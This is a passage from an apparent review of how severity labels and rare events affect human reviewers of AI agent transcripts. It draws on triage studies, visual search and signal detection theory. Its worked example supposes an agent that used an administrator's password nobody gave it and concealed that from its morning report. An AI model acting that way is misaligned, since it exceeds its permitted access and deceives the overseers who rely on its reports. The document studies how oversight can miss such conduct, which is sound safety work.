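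Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, ran the same 960 prompts on OpenEvidence, a service for physicians that retrieves medical literature before answering. Two of the researchers had also worked on the ChatGPT Health test. OpenEvidence undertriaged 12.5% of emergencies, all in versions without test results, and misleading remarks had no detectable effect. It declined to give a level in 65 responses, all to symptom-only cases at the low end of the scale. The undertriage rate is far below ChatGPT Health's 52%, but both figures rest on the same four versions of two illnesses, so they are weak evidence of how the two services compare on other emergencies.

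Later work covers more severe cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three models answered questions about breathing problems. Each gave 50 responses to high-risk cases and 100 to the rest. ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged in 8% of its high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. In the other responses, the rates were 3%, 6% and 9%. If the other cases include some at the lowest triage level, part of the gap between them and the high-risk cases is automatic, because a model can't undertriage a lowest-level case.

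The shortage of severe cases is an even bigger problem in field studies. For *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) searched for prospective studies with real patients and found four, all of tools that follow fixed rules or decision trees. Undertriage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, but the studies defined it differently. One tool identified every emergency in its study, but there were only ten. A tool that misses a quarter of emergencies would still identify all ten about 6% of the time.

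### The pull of the middle level

ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale and worst at its ends. Ramaswamy and colleagues call this central-tendency bias and suggest it may come from training data in which extreme cases are underrepresented. Another explanation is that choosing the middle limits how far wrong an uncertain guess can be. OpenEvidence's results fit neither explanation neatly, because it overtriaged 68% of the cases that needed only home care but undertriaged few emergencies.

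Triage nurses may also favor the middle of the scale, since the most common undertriage in Sax and colleagues' California data was a level 3 that should have been a level 2. *The effect of centrality bias on triage nurses in the emergency department* (Shlenger, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial designed to test whether this bias contributes to wrong triage levels. Between April and November 2021, one group of experienced nurses at an emergency department's triage station used the five-level Canadian scale, while another used the same scale with level 3 removed. Neither group saw the other's ratings.

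Nurses who can't choose the middle level have to decide whether a patient is more or less urgent than that, so the comparison directly tests the middle level's influence. Removing the level doesn't always help patients, though. If a nurse would have put a patient who should be at level 2 at level 3, the patient benefits if the nurse now chooses 2 but is worse off if the nurse chooses 4. Similarly, if a company labels transcripts "low", "moderate" and "high", dropping "moderate" helps only if reviewers or models then label the doubtful severe cases "high".

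### People miss rare targets

The share of severe signals that reviewers notice, 80% in the example, depends partly on how often they expect to find one. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner drew vision researchers' attention to this problem in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). When they cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Training doesn't remove it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible.

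Researchers have proposed several reasons why people miss rare targets. People may demand more evidence before they call something a target, or stop searching too soon, as *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* explains. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute misses mainly to mind wandering, based on a study of 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of trials. Managers may need to give reviewers a clearer criterion if they demand too much evidence, or shorter shifts if their minds wander.

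Rare severe cases are even easier to miss when they look ordinary. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* reviews evidence that searchers tend to miss atypical members of a category more often than typical ones, and a theory that searchers find only the most obvious or typical targets when targets are rare. By that theory, a reviewer who rarely sees severe cases would still catch an agent deleting a database, but might miss one borrowing a password.

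Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) show in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* that adding reviewers can increase the share of rare cases missed. They reanalysed experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the pictures showed cancerous cells, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Taking the majority verdict of seven students on each picture raised the miss rate. A majority vote amplifies whatever the typical voter does, so it makes errors more common when each voter is wrong more than half the time. At less extreme prevalences, individual students missed fewer than half of the cancerous cells, and voting helped.

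Those students had no feedback during the main task, but they knew in advance how many of the pictures would show cancerous cells. This matters because rarity can also push people the other way. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes earlier work in which people became more willing to call something a target as targets grew rarer, and explains that feedback can determine the direction of this effect when people don't know the prevalence beforehand. Overseers seldom get quick feedback on their decisions, but that may not protect them, because someone who opens a pile marked "low" has already been told that severe cases there are rare, as the students had.

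Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images for training AI. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images in every condition, but either 20% or 50% of the practice images, on which labellers received feedback. Labellers missed fewer cancerous cells with the 50% practice set, so a team can change what its reviewers expect without changing the mix of real cases. This is one of the few measures that have worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven manipulations, including searching in pairs and forcing people to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. Planting test cases in a safety queue applies the same idea.

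In the flagged pile of the worked example, 0.9% of signals are severe, close to the 1% prevalence at which Wolfe's searchers missed 30% of targets. Cancer is rarer still in mammography screening, at three or four cases per 1,000 women. Reading a transcript differs from searching a picture, so the laboratory figures don't transfer directly, but they suggest that noticing 80% of severe signals is optimistic. In the low pile, about one signal in 49,000 is severe.

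### What deliberate overtriage costs

If missing a severe signal is much worse than reading a harmless one, a team could overtriage on purpose by lowering the model's threshold for flagging a signal. Suppose this raises the model's sensitivity from 90% to 99% and lowers its specificity from 98% to 90%. The model would then flag about 10,018 signals instead of 2,018. On average, the 8,000 extra signals would include 1.8 severe ones.

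Reading those 8,000 signals at five minutes each takes 667 hours, roughly a month's work for four more full-time reviewers. If the reviewers still notice 80% and escalate 70% of what they notice, the team gains one extra escalation a month. That may be worthwhile when the signal is an agent acting unchecked in a company's systems with an administrator's password. It is also a much better use of the time than a larger random audit, because 8,000 signals drawn at random from the original low pile would contain only about 0.16 severe ones on average.

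But the calculation assumes that reviewers notice the same share of severe signals as before. Severe signals now make up one in 506 of what they read instead of one in 112. If this lowers the share they notice from 80% to below about 73%, they will escalate fewer severe signals than they did when the model flagged a fifth as many signals overall. No experiment described here measured the effect of that change in frequency, but a seven-point drop is small compared with the drop Wolfe and colleagues found between 50% and 1% prevalence. Hiring enough reviewers to keep up with the queue doesn't prevent such a drop, because severe signals are just as rare in what each of them reads.

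Overtriage of harmless cases also doesn't show that a system is careful with severe ones. ChatGPT Health overtriaged 65% of the cases that belonged at home and OpenEvidence 68%, yet their rates of missed emergencies differed fourfold. The false alarms and the misses come from different kinds of signal, but a team that sees many false alarms may assume that its model errs on the side of caution.

A narrower form of overtriage takes less reviewer time. A company could copy the California hospitals' heart-tracing protocol and send a reviewer every transcript in which an agent uses a password that nobody gave it, whatever its severity label. If this rule flags 200 harmless transcripts a month, reading them takes about 17 hours and barely lowers the share of serious cases among the transcripts reviewers see. The rule would have caught the overnight database agent, but it doesn't help with dangers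 that nobody has yet thought to write a rule for.

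## Anchoring on the first label

If a rule sent every transcript involving a borrowed password to a reviewer, someone would read the overnight transcript, but they would still see the label "low" at the top. The label would probably make the reviewer less suspicious. Some reduction in suspicion is justified, because labels are informative if the model sorts transcripts better than chance. The reviewer has anchored only if their level of suspicion ends up closer to the label than the label's track record and the transcript's contents together justify.

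*Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* gives an example of anchoring from the emergency department, where physicians send home some patients in the low-acuity area who would have been admitted if they had been in the high-acuity area. The area deserves some weight because someone usually chose it after looking at the patient, so the paper goes too far in calling it irrelevant information.

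### How far a label should move a reviewer

Suppose 2% of a company's transcripts are severe, and the model gives a "low" label to 30% of the severe ones and 90% of the harmless ones. Before seeing the label, a reviewer should put the odds that a transcript is severe at 1 to 49. A "low" label is three times as common among harmless transcripts as among severe ones, so by Bayes' rule a reviewer who sees one should divide those odds by three, which gives 1 to 147, or a probability of about 0.7%.

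The reviewer then reaches the step where the agent logs in with the administrator's password. If such a login is 50 times as common in severe transcripts as in harmless ones, the odds rise to 50 to 147, a probability of about 25%. Without the label, they would have risen to 50 to 49, or about 50%. The reviewer is right to let the label halve the estimate, but a reviewer who puts the risk at only 5% after reading about the login has anchored on the label. Even a 25% chance that an agent is misusing an administrator's account is ample reason to call somebody.

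This calculation treats the label and the login as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose instead that the model doesn't count borrowed passwords as a problem, so that among transcripts containing one, it labels severe and harmless cases "low" equally often. The label then doesn't help the reviewer tell which of these transcripts are severe, and the right answer goes back to 50%, even though "low" is still a good sign for transcripts in general. To know how much weight a label deserves, a team therefore has to check how well it works for the particular danger.

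Some medical researchers count a judgment as anchored only if it is wrong. *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes* (2024), a study of 68 hospital residents, defines anchoring as sticking to an incorrect diagnosis despite later conflicting information. This definition makes anchoring easy to count, but a reviewer who correctly arrives at 25% and turns out to be wrong about the transcript has not anchored in the sense that matters here.

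### Framing and confirmation bias

Psychologists often use "framing" to mean something narrower than the whole effect of a label on its reader. Monick and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, define it as judging the same information differently when it is presented differently. Experiments on framing typically change the wording of a case but not its facts. *Framing of clinical information affects physicians' diagnostic accuracy* (2019) describes one in which doctors read about a patient whose symptoms suggested a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung. All of the doctors considered embolism when the wording pointed towards it, compared with half when it didn't.

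Monick and Zhang gave the same case to 39 emergency physicians in Philadelphia. One version opened with the patient's recent surgery and used the textbook word "hemoptysis". The other scattered the same facts through the text and wrote "blood-tinged sputum". The presentation affected whether physicians listed embolism at all. Among the 32 who did, the odds of listing it first were about 14 times as high with the first version, although with so few people the true ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 86. Both versions contained the same information, so extra information can't explain the difference. A severity label does add information, so a reader who changes their judgement after seeing one isn't necessarily biased.

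*Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (Martínez and Martínez, 2026) describes confirmation bias as seeking and favouring evidence for a hypothesis already formed, and anchoring as giving too much weight to the starting point itself. The paper suggests telling them apart by looking at which tests a physician orders. A physician who orders the test that could support a diagnosis and skips those that could point elsewhere is probably showing confirmation bias. A reviewer of the overnight transcript might likewise search for signs that the agent had permission and never check whose account it used, and so never collect the evidence that could change their judgment.

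Most research on anchoring uses numbers. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, finds that considering a number before making an estimate shifts the estimate towards that number by an average of 0.825 standard deviations, which is a large effect. The effect is weaker or absent when the number is random, and weaker when people have an incentive to be accurate.

The cause is less clear. A common explanation is that people start at the anchor, move away from it step by step and stop too soon. If so, people with less time should end up closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four experiments with 898 people and found no such effect of time. "Adjusting too little" is therefore safest as a description of where people end up, not how they got there. In one of the four experiments, people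 chose between two answers instead of giving an estimate, and the anchor had no detectable influence on them. That is some reason for caution in applying anchoring findings to oversight, where the final decision is often whether to escalate. But the task was to judge whether a grid held more *b*s or *d*s, which is very different from reading a transcript.

### Heart failure in the triage note

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked for anchoring in the records of 108,019 emergency visits to 104 facilities run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. All the patients had heart failure and came in short of breath. Worsening heart failure is an obvious explanation for shortness of breath, but an embolism can also cause it, and missing one is dangerous.

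Before a physician sees a patient, a triage nurse fills in a field called "Patient Visit Reason". In 4.1% of the visits (4,392), the nurse's entry mentioned heart failure, as in "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath/congestive heart failure). Ly and colleagues asked whether physicians looked less hard for an embolism when the entry mentioned heart failure. They compared visits to the same physician and adjusted for the patient's age, history of heart failure, and risk factors for embolism such as recent cancer and a fast pulse. They excluded patients who had recently filled a prescription for blood thinners.

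| Adjusted result | Entry named heart failure | Entry did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Time from arrival to that test, if tested | 90.4 min | 74.9 min |
| Blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism found during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism found within 30 days, including the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Physicians were about a third less likely to test for embolism when a patient's entry named heart failure, but embolism was about as common in these patients as in the others. Ly and colleagues infer that the entry did not help predict embolism, but that it led physicians to test less and so delayed some diagnoses. This inference holds only if the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, the entry itself influenced the physicians, and the 30-day count is a fair measure of who had an embolism at the visit.

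Nurses' mentions of heart failure were not random. Patients whose entries mentioned it were less likely to have a fast pulse (14% against 21%), low blood oxygen (7% against 13%) or chronic lung disease (52% against 69%), and more likely to have been in hospital for heart failure in the past year (44% against 26%). Adjusting for these and other recorded differences narrowed the gap in testing only slightly, from 5.2 percentage points to 4.6, which is reassuring. But the records didn't capture everything a physician could see. For example, a patient with two swollen legs probably has worsening heart failure, and one who coughs up blood may well have an embolism. A nurse may also have known that a patient came in every few months with the same problem.

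Patients may also have influenced both the nurse and the physician. The entry is based on what the patient reports, and someone who tells the nurse that their heart failure is acting up will probably tell the physician the same thing. Ly and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. The explanation is plausible, because a diagnosis suggested by the patient did influence physicians in an experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues, which Martínez and Martínez discuss. If it is right, removing the words from the entry would change little. Every patient in the study also already had heart failure on record, so the entry mostly made a known fact more prominent. This makes the case closer to framing than the word "anchoring" implies.

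The 30-day comparison is the most useful part of the design because it tests whether the entry predicted embolism. After adjustment, the embolism rate was 0.06 percentage points higher among patients whose entry named heart failure, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 points lower to 0.36 higher. Even at the lower end, embolism would have been only about a fifth rarer among these patients, while physicians tested them a third less. A small drop in risk could still explain the larger drop in testing, because physicians order a test when their suspicion passes some level, and many borderline patients could fall just below it.

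The comparison also assumes that an embolism found in the following month was already there at the visit. Some clots may have formed later, especially in patients confined to a hospital bed. If patients with worse heart failure formed more of these new clots, fewer of them had an embolism at the visit than the 30-day count suggests, and testing them less was partly justified. But if later doctors also settled on heart failure and never looked for a clot, the count is too low for these patients and the case for anchoring is stronger than it appears.

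The finding about late diagnosis depends on two patients. Physicians found an embolism during the visit in 2 of the 4,392 patients whose entry named heart failure and in 231 of the other 103,627. At the second group's rate, they would have found about 10 in the first group. Chance alone would produce two or fewer about 0.3% of the time, so it is an unlikely explanation. If physicians had found three more, the probability of a count that low would have been about 7%.

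In a commentary on the study, the Yale physician F. Perry Wilson used the raw counts to estimate that physicians missed 95% of the embolisms at the visit when the entry named heart failure and 79% when it didn't. By his estimate, then, most of these patients left without the diagnosis even when nothing in the entry pointed away from it. Ly and colleagues think anchoring is probably a small cause of late diagnosis compared with others.

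Wilson's counts also provide some evidence against anchoring. If the entry only made physicians require more reason to test, the patients they still tested should have had the strongest signs of an embolism, and more of their tests should have been positive. Instead, tests found embolisms in 2 of 360 tested patients with the entry (0.6%), compared with 231 of 13,886 without it (1.7%). With only two positive results, this difference could easily be due to chance. It could also mean that physicians chose the wrong patients to test, or that patients with the entry were less likely to have an embolism that day.

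The 15.5-minute delay is also ambiguous. Ly and colleagues measured it from the patient's arrival and did not adjust for triage level. If nurses gave these patients less urgent levels, the patients may have spent some of that time in the waiting room. Physicians may also have waited for the heart failure test result before considering an embolism, which can be sensible.

The study provides good evidence that physicians investigate differently when a triage note names heart failure, but weaker evidence that the note causes the difference. Ly and Song (2023), two of the study's researchers, agreed in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, a reply to critics, that earlier work on anchoring had dealt with numbers and that controlled experiments with diagnoses would be useful.

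### Experiments with a misleading first diagnosis

Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, had already run something close to such an experiment. They asked 156 Swiss medical students to assess a mannequin that simulated a patient having a heart attack. The patient said he had phoned his family doctor, who sent him to hospital. Each student heard one of three randomly assigned versions of the doctor's opinion, which were that it was a suspected heart attack, a suspected pulmonary embolism, or just an emergency. The patient's other answers followed the same script for every student.

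Among students who heard no diagnosis, 92% recognised the heart attack. The share fell to 27% among those who heard "embolism", although they had five minutes for the assessment instead of four. In a second trial with 44 physicians, the share who recognised it fell from 95% to 65%. Random assignment removes the main doubt about the Veterans Affairs data, because apart from the students' extra minute, only the first diagnosis differed.

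A doctor's opinion over the phone is weak evidence, and a few questions about the pain would have outweighed it, but the misled students mostly didn't ask them. Those who asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread were more likely to get the diagnosis right. Yet students whose answers to an earlier questionnaire showed they knew these were typical symptoms of a heart attack were no more likely to ask. The misled students also did little to confirm the embolism, typically asking only one question about its symptoms or risk factors. Many seem to have accepted the first diagnosis without trying to confirm it or rule it out, which doesn't fit textbook anchoring or confirmation bias very well.

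Routine protected the physicians better than it did the students. Among those who heard "embolism", 91% of physicians and 54% of students either recognised the heart attack or ordered a full heart tracing, which would probably have revealed it. But the physicians' trial was small, and Meyer and colleagues stopped it at an early check because the effect on diagnosis was already clear. Trials stopped for this reason tend to exaggerate effects.

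Students given a correct first diagnosis asked five questions before settling on an answer, instead of seven. Their accuracy rose only from 92% to 94%, but there was little room for improvement. A harder case might have shown more benefit, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether first diagnoses help or hurt on balance.

*The impact of the framing effect on performance* (Ferreira, Bishop and Gopalan, 2025) found no effect in a similar simulation, but the result is better read as inconclusive than as evidence that misleading handovers are harmless. The researchers told 34 junior anaesthetic doctors in South Africa that a patient on a ventilator was either previously healthy (the neutral handover) or a poorly controlled asthmatic (the misleading one). The patient's oxygen level then fell because mucus had blocked the breathing tube. The median time to the right diagnosis was 240 seconds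 in both groups, but the simulation ended 240 seconds after the oxygen began to fall. At least half of each group had therefore reached the limit, and the median could hardly have shown a longer delay. Twelve of 17 doctors considered the correct diagnosis after the neutral handover and nine of 17 after the misleading one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### Surveys of triage nurses

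People who write first-pass labels can anchor too. Egoda Kapuralalage, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical decision-making*, surveyed 78 triage nurses at one Australian hospital in 2023. The nurses answered questions designed to detect cognitive biases and assigned triage levels to patients in six written cases. About 82% showed anchoring, but the researchers found no statistically significant link between any of the biases and how accurately the nurses assigned levels. The researchers suggest that biases may have limited influence on well-trained nurses.

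The data are too limited to support that conclusion. If 82% of the nurses showed anchoring, only about 14 did not, and a comparison of 64 nurses with 14 on six cases each could miss a fairly large difference. The nurses also read the cases online, without interruptions or a crowded waiting room. More importantly, the survey compared nurses who were more and less prone to bias when assigning levels themselves. It didn't test whether nurses would correct a wrong level they had been given, so it provides little evidence about overseers who receive labels from someone else.

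A larger survey suggests the opposite. According to a summary by AONL, an American association of nurse leaders, 208 emergency nurses at four hospitals chose the "cognitively unbiased" triage response only 51% of the time for a patient at the highest severity. But the researchers counted the other responses as biased, even though some may have come from lack of knowledge or an honest difference of opinion.

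Reviews of past cases have a similar weakness. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* describes a study of patients who needed intensive care within 48 hours of being sent from emergency departments to ordinary wards. Anchoring was the most prominent bias behind the mismatched diagnoses in 2019. But reviewers already know that the first assessment failed, and Martínez and Martínez cite evidence that even experts on diagnostic error often disagree about which biases a case shows.

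### A nurse's diagnosis and a model's severity level

Meyer and colleagues' results show that a wrong first opinion can stop trained people from collecting evidence that would have corrected it. The same probably holds for reviewers of AI systems, since the effect doesn't depend on the opinion being medical. The size of the effect is much harder to generalize, because a diagnosis and a severity level convey different information.

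"Heart failure" names a cause and suggests a test, whereas "low" names no cause and mainly suggests that there is nothing to find. The misled participants in the Swiss simulation still believed they had an emergency, because an embolism and a heart attack can both kill. A wrong "low" could have a larger effect because it removes the urgency as well as the right explanation. It could also have a smaller effect, because it gives the reviewer no competing explanation for the administrator's password. Martínez and Martínez consider it an open question whether the triage levels on hospital record screens work as neutral starting points or as hypotheses that people try to confirm.

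A severity level also affects how soon someone looks at a case, which complicates repeating Ly and colleagues' analysis with levels in place of diagnoses. If physicians ordered fewer tests for patients at level 4, a researcher would have to separate the level's effect on the physicians' judgement from the effect of the patients waiting two more hours.

How much trust a label deserves depends on its source. A triage nurse has seen the patient and may know something that isn't in the record, so a physician who defers to the nurse's note is sometimes right for reasons researchers can't observe. A model usually works from the same transcript as the reviewer, although it may have processed all four hundred steps where the reviewer skimmed forty. Its track record is also easier to measure. A company can count how often "low" turns out to be wrong for each kind of danger and work out how much the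 label should influence a reviewer, at least for dangers common enough to count. But a model that misjudges one borrowed password will probably misjudge the next hundred, and every reviewer will start from the same wrong label.

A severity level shown alone can also hide the fact that a case was borderline. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, in borderline cases, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent of the two acceptable levels 60.8% of the time.

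None of the experiments described here varied a severity level while keeping the case and the waiting time the same. A company could do this by randomly assigning reviewers to see the overnight transcript labelled "low", labelled "high" or unlabelled, at the same point in their shift. Each reviewer would estimate the probability that the transcript is severe before opening it and again after reading the login. The company could use Bayes' rule and the model's track record to calculate the estimate each group should reach, and any further shift towards the label would be anchoring.

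## How a label moves the reviewer's evidence threshold

After estimating how likely a transcript is to be severe, a reviewer still has to decide whether to escalate it. Two reviewers might both think there is a 25% chance that the overnight transcript is severe, yet one calls the head of security and the other opens the next file because they differ in how much evidence they need to escalate. A label could change how much evidence reviewers need, or it could make them worse at telling severe transcripts from harmless ones. Signal detection theory measures these two effects separately.

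### Discrimination and threshold

A reviewer's hit rate, H, is the share of severe transcripts that they call severe. The severe transcripts they call harmless are misses. Their false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless transcripts that they call severe.

Under the theory, each transcript leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion. Severe transcripts leave more on average, but the amounts vary, so severe and non-severe transcripts form two overlapping bell curves. In the simplest version, the curves are equally wide. The reviewer calls a transcript severe if their suspicion is above some cut-off. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. The evidence threshold, c, is how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between the peaks, so a reviewer with a positive c needs more evidence than one with a c of zero.

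Nobody can observe a reviewer's suspicion, but the two rates are enough to work out both numbers:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Z(50%) is 0, Z(84%) is about 1 and Z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who catches 84% of severe transcripts and raises false alarms on 16% of harmless ones therefore has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2 and a c of 0. Many papers call d′ "sensitivity", which in medicine usually means the hit rate.

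Now suppose that a "low" label moves this reviewer's threshold to 0.5 and leaves d′ at 2. The hit rate falls to 69% and the false-alarm rate to 7%. In a pile of 10,000 transcripts, 1% of them severe, the results are:

| | c = 0 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe transcripts caught | 84 | 69 |
| Severe transcripts missed | 16 | 31 |
| False alarms | 1,571 | 661 |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 93% |

Reviewers miss nearly twice as many severe transcripts, but their accuracy rises by nine percentage points because there are 99 harmless transcripts for every severe one. A company that tracked only accuracy would record an improvement.

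A count of misses alone also wouldn't show whether the reviewer's threshold or discrimination had changed. A reviewer whose discrimination (d′) fell from 2 to 1, with the threshold (c) still at 0, would also catch 69% of severe transcripts, but would raise false alarms on 31% of the harmless ones. The two problems need different remedies, because clearer instructions about what to escalate can move a threshold, but better discrimination takes training, time or tools.

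### When a higher threshold is the right response

The higher threshold in the table's second column may still be the better choice. It avoids about 61 false alarms for each extra miss, so a company should prefer it if it would rather miss one extra severe transcript than investigate 61 more harmless ones. More generally, if severe transcripts are rarer among those labelled "low", a reviewer should need more evidence before calling one of them severe.

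The theory also gives the size of the justified shift. A suspicion level x standard deviations above the midpoint is e^(d′x) times as common among severe transcripts as among harmless ones. The "low" label in the earlier Bayes' rule example divided the odds by three, so the reviewer needs evidence three times as strong to reach the same probability. This raises the cut-off by ln(3)/d′, or 0.55 standard deviations when d′ is 2. The shift in the table, which looked like a bias, is slightly smaller than this label would justify.

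In that example, the model gave "low" to 30% of severe transcripts and 90% of harmless ones. The other labels are therefore seven times as common among severe transcripts, and an ideal reviewer would lower the threshold by 0.97 on seeing one of them. If c = 0 was right for the company before it had labels, the results per 1,000 severe transcripts are:

| | No labels | Labels, ideal shifts |
|---|---|---|
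| Caught among the 300 labelled "low" | 252 | 202 |
| Caught among the 700 labelled higher | 589 | 683 |
| Total caught | 841 | 885 |
| False alarms among harmless transcripts | 16% | 10% |

With labels, the reviewer catches more severe transcripts overall and raises fewer false alarms, despite missing 50 more of those that the model mislabelled. Those extra misses alone are not a good reason to reject labels, because the gain elsewhere is larger. But that gain comes entirely from the transcripts labelled higher. If labels make reviewers less likely to act on "low" transcripts without making them more likely to act on the others, the company gets the extra misses without any extra catches to offset them.

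The calculation also holds only if the label adds information beyond what the reviewer reads. If the model doesn't detect a danger, such as a borrowed password, the justified shift is zero. A reviewer who still makes the usual shift of 0.55 catches 67% of the severe cases instead of 84%.

The evidence threshold should also depend on how much harm a missed case would do. The overnight agent left the password out of its morning report, and a transcript labeled "low" because an agent concealed something may be more dangerous than the average severe one. If missing such a transcript does three times as much harm, that cancels the effect of a label that divides the odds by three, and the threshold should stay the same.

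Finally, reviewers need to know how often a "low" label is wrong. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, practising radiologists took a computer system's false-alarm rate into account when it called a mammogram positive, but not when it called one negative. The difference is partly justified, because a false-alarm rate reveals little about a negative finding. The number of cancers the system misses is more relevant there. The equivalent in a safety queue is the number of severe signals labelled "low", which random audits of the low pile can hardly measure when severe signals are rare. Reviewers may therefore have no sound basis for deciding how far a "low" label should move their evidence threshold.

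### Recommendations lowered the threshold in word puzzles

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested whether AI advice moves people's thresholds when their accuracy stays the same. They gave 290 UK adults puzzles that each contained 16 words and a proposed theme, and asked whether the theme was really present. Some of the words were red herrings. The researchers generated the AI's answers with GPT-4, calibrated them to be right 70% of the time, and gave the same answers to everyone who received AI help. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five interfaces. One offered no AI help, and the table compares the other four with it.

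| Interface | Difference in c from no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Exploration tools, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

People who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Benk and Miller found no significant difference among the five groups in overall accuracy or d′, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would have missed that the interface changed which mistakes people made. People given only a recommendation were also faster, averaging 29 seconds per puzzle, compared with 48.5 seconds for those who explored without one.

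The shift was less clearly harmful than the paper's phrase "hidden bias" implies. The threshold without AI was about 1.16, which is very cautious, so the recommendations moved people towards the midpoint. A lower threshold could mean more false accusations in the forensic work that inspired the task, but it could be an improvement in a task where misses do more harm.

Knowing more about word puzzles predicted better discrimination but had no effect on the threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. Their participants were all lay people, though, so the finding concerns people who are good at word puzzles. Similar average thresholds also don't by themselves show that a recommendation shifts the thresholds of knowledgeable and less knowledgeable people equally.

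For AI pre-triage, the biggest gap in the evidence is the effect of a "low" label. Benk and Miller found a shift towards accepting a proposed match, which resembles the effect of a "high" label. We can only infer that a "low" label shifts the threshold the other way, because they report thresholds by interface and not by what the AI recommended. If that shift were equally large, it would cut the hit rate in the worked example from 84% to between 75% and 79%, a smaller loss than the assumed shift of 0.5 causes.

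### "Cancer absent"

*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) is a closer test of a "low" label. Across four experiments, 152 students searched mammograms for cancer. Each student saw 300 images, and the researchers had inserted a cancerous mass into 30 of them. A message beside the image, supposedly from a detection system, flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images. The flag read "Cancer Present" in two experiments and "Cancer Likely" in the other two. Unflagged images carried no message in two experiments and either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" in the other two.

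Students needed more evidence to report a cancer when the system had not flagged the image. Overall, their ability to distinguish cancer from non-cancer did not differ between flagged and unflagged images, although it did in some versions of the task. The flag therefore mainly affected their threshold, in the direction that Benk and Miller's result only suggests.

Some of that shift was justified. The system left a third of the cancers and two-thirds of the normal images unflagged, so a flag should have doubled the odds of cancer and no flag should have halved them. For a reader with a d′ of 2, the ideal gap between the two thresholds is ln(4)/2, or about 0.69. Patterson and Kunar tested whether the thresholds differed, not whether they differed by too much. The students couldn't have worked out the right gap, because nobody told them how accurate the system was and they got no feedback during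 the main task.

A system that shows no message on unflagged images and one that labels them "absent" identify exactly the same images, so the "absent" message adds no information. Yet students were less willing to report a cancer on an unflagged image when every image carried a message, and they missed more cancers overall. A justified rise in the threshold should reduce false alarms in return, but Patterson and Kunar found no difference in those. This is some of the best evidence that a negative label can push people further than it should. However, the experiments compared separate groups of students, and no group searched without the system, so the results can't show whether the messages were worse than no help at all. In the second experiment, students also missed more of the cancers that the system had flagged than of those it hadn't, which the researchers couldn't explain.

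Warnings about errors help only if they are strong. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, told participants about the drawbacks of relying on computer-aided detection before they searched for cancers. The first version of the warning made no difference, but one with stronger instructions reduced over-reliance, including when cancers were rarer. A line of small print under a severity label is probably closer to the first version.

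### Omission, commission and the missing alert

Kahn and colleagues divide automation bias errors into two kinds: omission, when a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and commission, when a person follows a wrong instruction from the system. They discuss the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver, who had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel, was watching a film.

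A wrong "low" label can cause a reviewer to miss evidence or to dismiss it. One reviewer skims the transcript because nothing has marked it as worrying, and never reaches a suspicious login. Another reads about the login but lets it pass because the model labeled the transcript low-severity. The second reviewer's threshold is too high. No threshold would have helped the first reviewer, who never saw the evidence, and in signal detection theory that error would appear mainly as lower discrimination.

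Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, explain why a missing alert is hard to question. An alert gives a clinician a claim to check, whereas a clean result requires no decision. The more often the system has been right, the more reassuring the absence of an alert becomes, and a clinician short of time has a ready reason to stop looking. If the patient turns out to be ill, the incident record shows that the clinician missed something, with no AI output to blame. Karraz and Shahin call this trust in a missing alert "AI Omission Trust" and also apply the term to low-risk scores.

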